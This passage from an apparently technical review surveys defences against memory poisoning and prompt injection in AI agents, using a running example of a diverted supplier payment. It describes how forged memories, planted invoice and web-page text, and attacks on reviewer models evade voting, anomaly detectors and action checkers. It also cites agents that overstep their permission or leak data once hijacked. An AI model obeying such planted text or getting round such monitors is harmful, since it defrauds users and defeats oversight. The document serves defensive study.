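Sharma's own defence rejects any memory without a valid digital signature, which stops an attacker who breaks into the database. Attackers who are ordinary users can still write signed memories, so the defence also uses a vote. The system retrieves 20 memories and has the model answer five times, each time from five of those memories drawn at random. A judging model then labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

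The guarantee follows from how often a planted memory can appear in the draws. With one planted memory among 20, the chance that a draw of five misses it is

p_clean = C(19, 5) / C(20, 5) = 15/20 = 0.75.

In the worst case, the model gives the attacker's answer whenever the planted memory is in the draw. The attacker then wins only if it appears in at least three of the five draws, and the chance of this is

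10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

So at most about 10.4% of such attacks should succeed, and the measured rate, 8.0%, is below this limit. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent and let it store the false claim itself. In that test, the defence reduced attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%. It also lowered the share of harmless questions answered correctly from 90% to 85% and required ten model calls per question instead of one.

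The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker plants more memories. The limit rises to 40% with two planted memories among 20, and to 68% with three. An operator therefore needs to know roughly how many memories an attacker could plant, which is possible if, for example, the system restricts how much each user can write.

Sharma also found that the attacker's success depended on how the system counted votes. The attacker won in 93.3% of cases when the system chose the most common wording among the five answers, but in 13.3% when it counted labels for the same answers. The false answers all repeated one specific claim in similar words, while the honest ones varied, so the false answers had the most common wording even though they were a minority. This comparison covers only 15 cases, but any check that looks for literal agreement could have the same problem.

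### One memory of Alder's account

Suppose the agent keeps a note of every payment to Alder. The January and February notes give the real account, which ends in 111, but because of the planted text, the March note gives one ending in 999. In April, A-MemGuard, which is designed for this kind of case, retrieves all three notes, finds a consensus for 111 and sets the March note aside.

Many agents will have only one relevant memory, either because Alder is a new supplier or because each new note replaces the last. The consensus is then whatever that note implies, so the note's departure from it is zero whether the account number is true or false. If there are two notes and they disagree, there is no majority to compare them with.

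Retrieving more memories doesn't solve this if they concern other suppliers. A note about a printing firm contains nothing about Alder's account, so three such notes might produce a consensus that the account is unknown. The single note about Alder would then differ from the consensus, again whether it was true or false. In either situation, the likelihood ratio is about 1. MemForm's unchanged result for attacks on the stored policy fits this reasoning, since its agent has only one policy.

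Even with three notes, the check can't distinguish an attack from a real change, and majority voting favors the old facts after a real change. If Alder moved to a new bank in March, the January and February notes outvote the only correct one, and the agent pays into the old account. For payments, asking the user about the disagreement would be safer than letting the majority decide.

### When the majority is wrong

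Wei and colleagues assume that most of the agent's memory is harmless. But the vote includes only the retrieved memories, and an attacker can write entries that resemble the expected request so that they are retrieved. A few forged entries in a store of thousands could therefore make up most of the four memories in the vote. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) argues that A-MemGuard fails once forged entries form the consensus. It would then set aside the true memories and help the attacker.

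False entries can also escape notice by looking ordinary. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studied forged notes that record a safety step, such as checking a source, as already done. It tested a simple detector that scores a note's familiarity by how many words it shares with the agent's usual notes. The detector was meant to stand in for a family of methods that flag unusual memories, including A-MemGuard and MEMSAD. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286, and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294, so at least one forgery looked more ordinary than any genuine note. With this detector in place, 85% of the reworded forgeries still succeeded against GPT-4o. Counting shared words is much cruder than comparing chains of reasoning, so the result is only weak evidence about A-MemGuard in particular.

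MemForm shows that the majority of an agent's memories can mislead it even when every memory is true. In one of its attacks, the agent keeps four of about nine genuine experiences, and the attacker influences only which four. With the attacker's selection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the proper decision in 28.8% of cases, compared with 96.2% when it could use all the experiences. The four experiences may all agree, so comparing them may not reveal an outlier.

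### Recording where a memory came from

One response to these problems is to judge a memory by its origin instead of its agreement with other memories. Signatures alone are not enough for this, because an agent that reads a poisoned web page and saves a summary of it will sign that summary with a valid signature.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore also records what each memory derives from. Every entry links to the earlier entries that the model used to write it, and each link is weighted by how strongly the new entry depends on the old one. If a chain of strong links leads back to an outside source, the new entry counts as untrusted. The agent can still recall it and mention it to the user, but the system refuses a sensitive action, such as a payment, if the justification relies on an untrusted memory.

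Ouyang and Hou tested this on three kinds of memory attack in a scripted simulation without live language models. MemLineage stopped all three, whereas signatures alone stopped one. They also ran six attacks from AgentDojo's banking setting on an agent they had deliberately made prone to obeying tool results. All six succeeded both without a defence and with signatures alone, but none succeeded against MemLineage. These tests show that the rule works when the links are right. They are too small and artificial to show how often it would fail in practice, and the attackers in the simulation didn't adapt.

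The weak point is estimating the weights, because nobody can directly observe how much a model relied on a particular text. In one of Ouyang and Hou's calculations, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before, so the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. A system that ignored links below 0.3 would lose track of the source by the fifth rewriting, so they recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of that length. But with a threshold that low, many harmless memories could become untrusted because of a slight connection to a web page.

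In outcome D, MemLineage could trace the false account number to the March invoice and refuse April's payment. It could also refuse the payment if the number were correct, because an honest invoice is an outside source too. The number's origin therefore doesn't help to distinguish a hijacked agent from an uncompromised one. Refusing payments because of it does limit what a hijacked agent can do, if the user or the bank can supply a trusted number instead. Ouyang and Hou let a value from an authorised source replace the untrusted one.

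### Checking that the recorded event happened

Rahman and Kim's defence checks whether a claimed event took place. It keeps a log, separate from the agent's memory, of the safety steps the agent has carried out. Only the trusted code that performs the steps can write to the log. If a memory would lead the agent to skip a step, the system searches the log for that step and that subject. It allows the skip if it finds a match, and otherwise carries out the step.

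Each log entry contains a code that depends on the previous one:

mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁),

where aᵢ is the action, xᵢ is its subject, sᵢ is the step number, ‖ means joining the items together, and HMAC_k is a function that nobody can compute without the secret key k. An attacker who altered an entry would need the key to make the codes match again. If the codes don't match, the system trusts nothing in the log and carries out the safety step.

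Rahman and Kim tested the defence with three language models on three tasks: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. Each model faced 480 attacks, 300 of which used reworded forgeries, and no attack succeeded. Without a defence, the reworded forgeries succeeded against GPT-4o in 98% of trials. Signatures hardly helped, because the attacker in this test had taken over a component with permission to write memories.

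The system blocked no justified skips in any combination of model and task, a false positive rate of 0%. This follows almost directly from the design, since the system always allows a skip that the log supports. An agent that repeated every safety step would be just as secure but would lose all the time that memory is supposed to save. Searching a log of 1,000 events took about 1.5 milliseconds.

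The protection covers only the decisions that the operator has connected to the log, so a forged memory can still cause harm through any other action. Rahman and Kim also note that a logged event never expires, so a check of Alder's details in January would justify skipping the check in April, even though the details might have changed by then.

For outcome D, the defence would stop a planted note that the user has already confirmed Alder's new account. It would not detect a false account number, because the number isn't a claim that some step took place. An operator could also log the account used for each payment. The March entry would then show that the agent had paid 111, contradicting the memory that gives 999. Unlike a vote among memories, this comparison works with a single relevant memory. It would fail if the March payment had gone to the attacker, as in outcome B, because the log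 would then contain the wrong account.

### Finding the deviant in a group of agents

When several agents share a task, a detector can treat their conversation as a graph. Each agent is a node, and a message from one agent to another is an edge. If xᵢ is a vector that represents what agent i writes, a simple measure of deviation is

dᵢ = |xᵢ − x̄ᵢ|,

where x̄ᵢ is the average vector of the agents with which it exchanges messages. An agent with a high score stands out from its neighbours, and the system can block its messages before they influence the others.

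*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents agents and their messages as a graph, and looks for anomalies in single agents, single messages and whole paths. Examining paths can reveal an attack in which every step looks acceptable. For example, one agent might read a private file and pass it to a second agent, which emails it to a stranger. A separate language model watches the conversation and can intervene.

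*BlindGuard*, which Miao, Liu and colleagues published in the same year, needs no examples of attacks for training. It represents each agent as a vector based on the agent's own messages, those of its neighbours and those of the whole group. Its developers add noise to the vectors of normal agents and train the detector to recognise the altered ones. This avoids the risk of learning the wording of one attack, but the method assumes that real attacks resemble the artificial deviations.

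In December 2025, a detector called XG-Guard added representations of individual words to those of whole sentences. This could matter for outcome B, because a vector for the whole sentence may barely change when "Pay Alder's invoice to account 111" becomes "Pay Alder's invoice to account 999". Comparing individual words is more likely to reveal the changed number, and can show an investigator which words raised the score.

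False alarms add up over a group's turns, just as they do over a single agent's actions. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of turns and six agents each took four turns, about 38% of harmless runs would trigger at least one alarm, assuming independent errors.

There is some evidence that comparison helps groups of agents complete tasks. Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on cooperating agents after an attacker had fed them misinformation. The share of tasks completed rose from 80% to 95%. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, it rose from 71% to 90%, but so did the share with a simpler defence, which used a language model to clean the retrieved memories without comparing them. Task success also doesn't measure how often a defence wrongly silenced a member of the group.

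That matters because people often build groups of agents to get different opinions. Suppose five agents review the payment to Alder, and four accept the account number on the invoice. The fifth has checked the bank's record of February's payment and objects. It deviates from the others as a hijacked agent would, and a system that blocked it would remove the only useful warning. The system could instead ask the dissenting agent for its evidence and check that evidence at the source.

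Agents that run on the same model may all agree on something false because their errors are related. If five copies of one model read the same altered invoice, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than a single copy's answer. It would probably help more to give one agent a different source, such as the bank's record, and compare the account number there with the one on the invoice before the payment goes out.

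## Studies of recorded agent runs

Most scaffolds keep a log of what the agent wrote, which tools it called, and what the tools returned. An operator can examine these logs without access to the model's activations, even for a commercial agent or a run that ended months ago. But unlike a live second run, a log can't show what the agent would have done without the planted text.

Two studies from 2026 appear to conflict on how well hijacking can be detected from logs of agent runs. In one, a small detector recognises nearly every hijacked run and usually finds the exact step where the attack entered. In the other, hijacked runs look like clean ones until the harmful action, and a trained classifier does no better than guessing on unfamiliar attacks.

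### A label for every step

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a detector on AgentDrift, their own dataset of 12,536 synthetic runs involving email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each step in a run has one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the Alder task |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The step serves the user's task | The agent finds the invoice |
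| Injection point | The tool result contains a planted instruction that the agent later follows | The agent reads the invoice |
| Hijacked | The action serves the attacker | The agent emails out the contact list |
| Resisted | The tool result contains a planted instruction that the agent refuses | The agent reads the invoice and rejects the planted line |

The run is a delayed hijack if the agent reads the invoice, pays Alder, emails out the contact list and then stores the payee. In a full hijack, every step after the injection point serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent obeys the attacker for one or two steps and then recovers. The dataset also includes 1,500 harmless look-alikes, such as a genuine request to forward a report to the company's own audit address.

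DriftNet converts the text of each step, including the agent's reasoning, into a vector. It also uses four numbers about the addresses in the tool call, such as whether an email is going to someone outside the user's known contacts and organisations. A model with fewer than 2 million parameters then classifies the whole run as hijacked or not and labels each step.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet once on 1,722 runs whose tasks did not appear in the training data. It flagged 763 of 775 hijacked runs and 14 of the 947 others. They summarise this with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of hijacked runs that the detector finds:

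F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Here P is 763/777, or 0.982, and R is 763/775, or 0.985, so F1 is 0.983. A perfect detector would score 1.

F1 depends on how common hijacks are, and they made up 45% of the test runs. If attackers hijacked 1 run in 1,000 and DriftNet's error rates stayed the same, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct and F1 would fall to about 0.12. The likelihood ratio would stay at about 67.

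The comparison in the table is with a simple baseline that uses six features of a run, such as its length, the number of outside recipients and the number of suspicious words. The baseline ignores the order of the steps.

| Type of run | Flagged by the baseline | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed hijack | 17.1% | 93.2% |
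| Ordinary harmless run | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Harmless look-alike | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Resisted attack | 17.0% | 0% |

DriftNet flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks, so on this dataset it is very good at distinguishing exposure to an attack from compromise. It also identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of hijacked runs, from which an investigator could tell what source to distrust.

It made few errors, most of them with high confidence. It gave 12 of the 14 false alarms a probability above 0.99, so a stricter threshold would remove few of them. Of the 12 hijacks it missed, 11 involved only internal actions, such as freezing a card or moving an email. In nine of the 12, the supposed injection point contained no readable instruction, which suggests that flaws in the data partly explain the misses.

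### Clues left by the generator

These results may not carry over to real agents, because one language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote all the runs. It produced the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and labels in a single response, so no agent actually read a planted instruction and decided what to do.

The generator's instructions probably made the runs easier to classify. According to *AgentDrift*, they required the agent to express belief in the planted text in a full hijack, to say what had gone wrong when it recovered from a partial hijack, and to give a specific reason for refusing in a resisted attack. The explanations for refusing average 54 words. DriftNet reads the agent's reasoning, so it can often find an explicit statement of what happened. Real agents state this less often. In Dong and colleagues' study of Qwen3-8B, fewer than half of the steps from failed attacks contained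 an explicit rejection.

Other clues have nothing to do with behaviour. The planted text almost always appears at the second or third step, and 28.9% of the planted texts name the same fictional internet domain. The simulated users are also a clue. Each run has a user, an employer and some contacts, and the programs that generated hijacked and harmless runs often drew these from separate sets, so the same user tended to appear in only one kind of run.

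Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured how well a run's world alone predicts whether the agent was hijacked. Their lookup ignores the agent's behaviour, finds the same world in the training data and predicts the most common label there. It was right for 86.9% of the test runs, compared with 55.0% for always answering "not hijacked".

DriftNet probably didn't depend entirely on this shortcut. Email runs in every category used the same worlds, and on another split of the dataset the lookup was right for only 47.7% of email runs. DriftNet still found 98.7% of the hijacked email runs and flagged 0.5% of the others. Memorising users is therefore unlikely to explain the email result, though the other clues still could.

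The test also leaves out some hard cases. Its runs have only 3 to 11 steps, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. Only about 10% of the harmless look-alikes involve an outside recipient, compared with 54% of hijacked runs. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the detector would work for an agent whose ordinary work includes emailing strangers or paying new suppliers.

Using a language model to read the logs may not be a good substitute. When the experimenters asked the generator model to check its own finished runs, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless look-alikes. Its explanations show that it often mistook suspicious content for an attack. A manual audit of 1,200 runs from all categories found that 99.6% were labelled correctly.

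### Drift in the canary experiment

The second study is the canary experiment by Wang, in which a unique code marks the planted text. Its 950 runs come from five language models that actually read the text and chose their own actions in a simulated environment. Wang measured drift from the task as

d = 1 − (u·v) / (|u| |v|),

where u and v represent the words in a step and in the task description, with more weight on rare words.

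In the scenario with the poisoned research note, drift rose only when the agent emailed the attacker. The final rise was smaller in the other scenarios. On average, the last step of an attacked run drifted 0.348 further than the last step of a clean run in the research-note scenario, but only 0.052 further when one agent passed the attack to another through memory. A threshold that worked for the research-note attack would probably miss many attacks passed through memory.

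Wang then trained a classifier on 21 features of each run. Its AUROC was 0.853 in an ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test runs came from the same scenarios. Part of that score came from recognising which language model was running, which helped because, without a defence, 53% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and none against the two Claude models.

When Wang left one scenario out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.57. A score below 0.5 means the classifier tended to rank clean runs as more suspicious than attacked ones.

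Even the 0.853 relied on information an operator wouldn't have. The most important feature was the average drift after the agent read the planted text. The experimenters could calculate this because the code showed when the text arrived, but in a real attack the attacker's text isn't marked.

### Why the two studies differ

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies tested different things.

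| | DriftNet | Wang's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the runs | One model writing complete fictional runs | Five models acting in a simulated environment |
| Input | The full text of each step and facts about recipients | 21 features, with drift the most important |
| New in the hardest test | The user's tasks | The attack scenario |
| Result of that test | F1 of 0.983 | AUROC of 0.39 to 0.57 |

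The features explain part of the gap. A measure of shared words can give similar scores to a report for the user's supervisor and one for an attacker, since both summarise the same note. DriftNet also checks whether the user knows the recipient, which is a much better clue in this scenario.

The test splits probably matter more. DriftNet was tested on new tasks, but the generator, the types of attack and many of the simulated users were the same as in training. Wang's classifier also did fairly well on familiar scenarios and failed only on new ones. Nobody has published a similar test of DriftNet. The closest evidence is from a text detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift. The detector was nearly perfect on that dataset but close to guessing on AgentDojo. DriftNet is a different detector and might do better, but its F1 score gives little reason to expect this.

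No experiment has changed the differences one at a time, so it is hard to say exactly how much each contributes. Running DriftNet on Wang's logs and Wang's features on AgentDrift would be an obvious start.

The studies also examine different parts of a run. DriftNet analyzes a completed run, including the hijacked steps, whereas Wang looked for a warning before the harmful step. A hijack can easily be obvious in the full log but undetectable one step before the harm.

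### Finding the source of an attack

Checking whether the agent completed its task is a poor way to find hijacked runs. Wang reports that DeepSeek Chat always completed the user's task, although 25% of the attacks on it succeeded.

Once an investigator knows about a harmful action, such as the extra email in the research-note scenario, the log can help show where the action came from. Wang's method searches earlier tool results and memory for words and codes of at least four characters from a tool call's arguments. It links the call to a source if they share at least three such items, or if the shared items cover at least 20% of the argument. The method correctly reconstructed the path of the attack in all 22 hijacked runs that Wang examined.

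This was probably easier than a real investigation because the attacks were undisguised and each included a distinctive code that the agent copied into its call. It is unclear how Wang chose the 22 runs, since the paper's results for undefended text attacks add up to 49 hijacked runs.

Like an influence score, matching text can reveal the source of an action but not whether the action was legitimate. In the research-note scenario, matching text traces both the supervisor's report and the attacker's copy to the same note.

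Matching also fails when the steps of an attack share no text. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. The download page contains a planted instruction, which makes the agent register the attacker's access key and later clear its working memory. The call that clears the memory has no arguments, so it contains no text to match.

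AgentTracer connects such steps through the agent's reasoning:

1. An investigator supplies a suspicious tool call, such as the one that cleared the memory.
2. The system finds the call in the log and goes back to the user's most recent request before it.
3. A language model reads the agent's reasoning to work out which earlier results led to each call.
4. The system compares each call's action, target and conditions with what the user's request allows.
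5. It follows the calls that don't fit backwards. If they lead to outside content, it reports that content as the source of the attack.

If the chain doesn't lead to outside content, AgentTracer treats the call as a possible misunderstanding or error. The investigator in the example would learn about the attacker's key and could revoke it.

Yao and colleagues tested this on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with 9,000 harmless tool calls from five months of use. AgentTracer found the exact point of entry in 94.17% of the attacks. On average, it recovered 90.25% of the malicious calls, and 93.56% of the calls in its reconstructed chains were malicious. The harmless calls added less difficulty than their number suggests, because the system uses the suspicious call to decide which part of the log to read. All 600 logs contained an attack, so the test didn't measure a false positive rate.

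AgentTracer needs a log of the agent's reasoning, which may be a growing problem as models write down less of their reasoning. It would also have trouble with outcome D, because the false account number entered memory in March and AgentTracer looks back only as far as April's request. Searching all the old logs for the account number would be cruder but could lead to the March invoice.

### Learning limits from past runs

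A system can also help stop an attack by using recorded runs to judge the agent's next action. *AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, Agent-Sentry, whose records resemble the system-call records Forrest and colleagues made for Unix programs. Agent-Sentry records which tools the agent used before each action that changes or sends something, and whether each argument came from the user's request or from an earlier tool result.

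Agent-Sentry learns from both harmless and attacked runs. It allows a new action if the action follows a pattern that occurred only in harmless runs, and blocks it if the pattern occurred only in attacked runs. If the pattern occurred in both or is new, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's request. This model receives no retrieved content, so text planted there can't reach it directly.

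According to the paper's summary, Agent-Sentry prevents over 90% of attacks that go beyond the agent's normal behaviour and preserves up to 98% of the agent's usefulness. These figures come from different tests. On the developers' own collection of 6,733 runs, Agent-Sentry stopped 90.54% of attacks and allowed 94.61% of harmless runs. On AgentDojo, it lowered the attack success rate from 47.69% to 3.70%. The 98% figure comes from the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed, which fell from 77.32% to 76.30%.

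The first result is optimistic because Agent-Sentry had learned from the same runs it was tested on. When it learned from half of them and was tested on all of them, it allowed only 79.55% of harmless runs. If it still allowed about 95% of the runs it had learned from, it must have allowed only about 64% of the rest. The same calculation gives about 70% when it learned from 90% of the runs. So Agent-Sentry may block around a third of unfamiliar harmless runs, which would give its alarms a likelihood ratio of at most about 3. The AgentDojo result doesn't settle whether it does, because the developers built their collection largely from AgentDojo's tasks.

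The patterns alone often can't distinguish an attack from ordinary work. After learning from every run, Agent-Sentry still had to send 62% of banking runs and 70% of Slack runs to the judge. The banking share was 48% when it had learned from only half the runs. It rose because the additional harmless runs contained some patterns previously seen only in attacks.

The patterns are still useful, since the judge alone let through 19.00% of attacks, compared with 9.46% for the full system, and allowed slightly fewer harmless runs. But in outcome B, an honest payment and a fraudulent one follow the same pattern, and the judge, like PlanGuard's, can't tell them apart without the invoice. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who imitate normal behaviour remain a problem.

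### Rebuilding the flow of control and data

AgentArmor, a system from ByteDance, doesn't need a collection of past runs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, treat the log of the current run as if it were a computer program. Before each tool call, their system builds three graphs:

1. The control-flow graph records the order of events and which earlier text led the agent to choose each tool.
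2. The data-flow graph records where each argument came from. It also includes effects that the log doesn't mention, such as the new folder that appears when an agent copies a code repository.
3. The program dependency graph combines the two.

AgentArmor then gives each item a level of confidentiality and a level of integrity, meaning how far to trust it. An item that draws on several sources takes the lowest integrity among them:

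I(v) = min I(u), over all sources u of item v.

AgentArmor blocks a flow from a less trusted source to an item that requires more trust. In outcome A, the decision to send an email comes from the invoice, which is less trusted than the user's request, so AgentArmor should block the email. The system can also stop confidential data from reaching a public destination.

Working out the dependencies is the difficult part. A language model reads the user's request, the earlier tool results and the agent's reasoning, and infers which of them led to the call. Because the model also reads the planted text, it may wrongly attribute the attacker's action to the user, and the later checks will then use the wrong level of trust.

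On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73% to 72%. Across nine styles of attack on a GPT-4o agent, it stopped 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded and 2% of the cases in which the agent had not carried out an injected action. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 85% and 8%. These results imply likelihood ratios of about 46 for GPT-4o and 11 for GPT-4o-mini, so a stop is considerably stronger evidence of hijacking with GPT-4o.

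Most of the remaining failures occurred when the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a file. AgentArmor can be set to forbid this, which stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Building the graphs is also slow, and took up most of the average run of about 21 seconds.

### Before and after the harm

Agent-Sentry and AgentArmor are preventive because they examine an action before the scaffold carries it out. DriftNet and AgentTracer are forensic because they read a log of what has happened. The same evidence can often serve either purpose. In Wang's research-note scenario, the attacker's address appears in the proposed email before it is sent. A scaffold that held every email to an unknown recipient could prevent the theft, but a monitor that read the log afterwards could only report it.

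A preventive check may have very little time to act. Wang found that GPT-4o-mini typically made the attacker's call in the step right after reading the planted text. DeepSeek Chat sometimes finished the user's task first and made the harmful call up to 12 steps later, so a monitor that became less strict after a few harmless steps would miss it.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest that DriftNet could also analyze runs while they are in progress, but they haven't tested this. DriftNet would then have to judge each step without the later steps it currently uses to interpret earlier ones. Even an alarm immediately after the first hijacked action would often be too late, because at least 38% of the hijacked runs in AgentDrift contain only one such action.

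Forensic work has the advantage that the investigator usually has a reason to suspect a particular run. If a payment has gone missing, the chance of a hijack might be 1 in 2, compared with 1 in 1,000 in routine monitoring. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 60 would raise the first chance to about 98% but the second to only about 6%. A check that produces too many false alarms to run on every task could still be very useful after an incident, as long as its likelihood ratio holds for the kinds of run that people investigate.

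An investigation can also prevent later harm. In outcome D, if a program compared each new memory with the payment log on the day the memory was saved, the operator would have until April's payment to correct the false account number.

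## Evidence from deployed systems and reported attacks

Several commercial agents now compare their proposed actions with the user's request before carrying them out. Their makers have explained how these checks work, but have published much less about how often the checks catch a hijack. Most publicly reported attacks are demonstrations by researchers. There seems to be no public case in which a mismatch between an agent's modules first revealed a hijack.

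### What the checkers receive

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a checker that Google has built into Chrome's browsing agent. The browser maker Brave is testing a browsing agent with a similar "alignment checker". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces most permission prompts in the company's coding agent. All three checkers are language models that their makers shield from untrusted content, unlike AlignmentCheck, which reads the whole trajectory. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the checker in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which lacks this protection. OpenAI lists tool outputs among the things the checker typically reads.

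| Product | What the checker receives | What it doesn't receive | What happens on an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | The user's goal and metadata about the action | Unfiltered web content | The planner gets feedback and can try again, or return control to the user after repeated failures |
| Brave | The system prompt, the user's request and the agent's response | Raw website content | The user gets a warning and must give explicit permission |
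| Claude Code (auto mode) | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The agent's own messages and all tool results | The agent gets a refusal with a reason; after 3 in a row or 20 in total, the user takes over |
| Codex (Auto-review) | User messages, agent updates, tool calls and tool outputs | No comparable restriction | The agent gets a refusal with a reason, and stops after repeated refusals |

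Brave warns that an attacker can still target the checker by planting text that shapes the agent's response, which the checker reads. Anthropic's classifier is less exposed to this because it doesn't receive the agent's explanations. Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

All four checkers have a reasonable chance of catching outcome A of the Alder example, since nothing in the user's request calls for emailing a contact list. Outcome B is harder for the shielded checkers to catch. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up. An account number from an invoice presents the same problem. The Codex reviewer could compare the number with the invoice, but then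 the attacker can use the invoice to address the reviewer directly.

Parker explains that, besides using the critic, Chrome limits the agent to websites relevant to the task, and that the agent tries to get the user's permission before any purchase, payment or message. The limit on websites could reduce the harm from a hijack that the critic misses.

Claude Code has an additional check for agents that delegate work. A sub-agent receives instructions from another agent as if they came from the user, so a planted task would look authorised, as in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Anthropic's classifier therefore examines the task when the first agent delegates it, while it can still compare the task with the user's real request. The classifier also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back, but if it raises an alarm then, the only effect is a warning added to the results.

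### What the published rates measure

Google and Brave give no miss rates or false positive rates in their descriptions. Anthropic and OpenAI do, but both companies sell the products they are measuring.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and errs on the side of blocking. The second reasons about the actions that the first has flagged. Anthropic reports these results:

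| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage misses more dangerous actions but makes an alarm much stronger evidence, raising the likelihood ratio for the synthetic attempts from about 12 to about 240. That ratio is higher than those of most of the research systems, though the harmless and dangerous actions come from different sources, which may make them easier to tell apart.

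None of the three sets consisted of hijacked runs. The 52 real cases come from agents that exceeded their permission while trying to help, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

The 0.4% is also a share of actions, so a session with 100 such tool calls would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But unless attackers had hijacked a substantial share of Gusto's sessions, a refusal multiplies the odds that a session was hijacked by at most about 10.

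The same article reports a test of auto mode against planted instructions. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even when the models ran without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average. The models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so the test shows almost nothing about the classifier.

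The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test are more informative. Auto-review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, preventing about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A competitor paid for this comparison, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

Trębacz and colleagues report a much higher figure from OpenAI's own testing. Auto-review rejected 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside services. The figure was 90.2% when the cases also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though the researchers consider most of the additional actions it missed too minor to block. Auto-review examines only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted environment in which Codex normally works, so it doesn't check attacks that stay inside. This may explain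 part of the gap from 69%. Trębacz and colleagues also found during testing that attackers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.9% if the users were right. That is doubtful, because people approve almost everything. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6% of them refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

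The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the result should concern developers whose products respond to an alarm by asking the user. Brave warns users only about actions that its checker has flagged, reasoning that frequent prompts teach people to ignore them.

An outside test of auto mode had far worse results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of the experiment, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's permission and blocked 19.8% of the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.96, which means that a block gave almost no information about whether an action was permitted. Auto mode allows some kinds of action without consulting the classifier, but it also missed 70.3% of the actions that exceeded permission in the category that the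 classifier reviews. The scenarios deliberately varied how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Like Anthropic's 52 cases, they tested excessive initiative rather than hijacking.

### Demonstrations by researchers

*When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the clearest example of a hijack that leaves an agent's plan and actions in agreement. The attack targeted a travel assistant that the researchers had built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI agents. At the end of each session, the assistant summarised the conversation and saved the summary to memory.

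The user asked the assistant to read a web page containing hidden instructions. Its reply looked normal, but the summary saved to its memory included the attacker's instructions under an invented heading, "validation goal". When the user returned days later to book a trip, the scaffold put this summary into the assistant's system instructions. The assistant then included the attacker's steps in its plan and followed them. It booked the trip successfully but also sent the booking details to the attacker inside a web address.

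The memory didn't match the first conversation, in which the user had stated no such goal, and the plan didn't match the request to book a trip. The action did match the plan, so comparing those two would have found nothing. A program that compared saved goals with the user's own messages might have caught the attack before the second session, but none was running. The researchers had also left Bedrock's protective filters off, and Amazon replied that switching on its filter for prompt attacks provides effective protection. That filter looks for exposure to an attack, so it doesn't depend on any mismatch.

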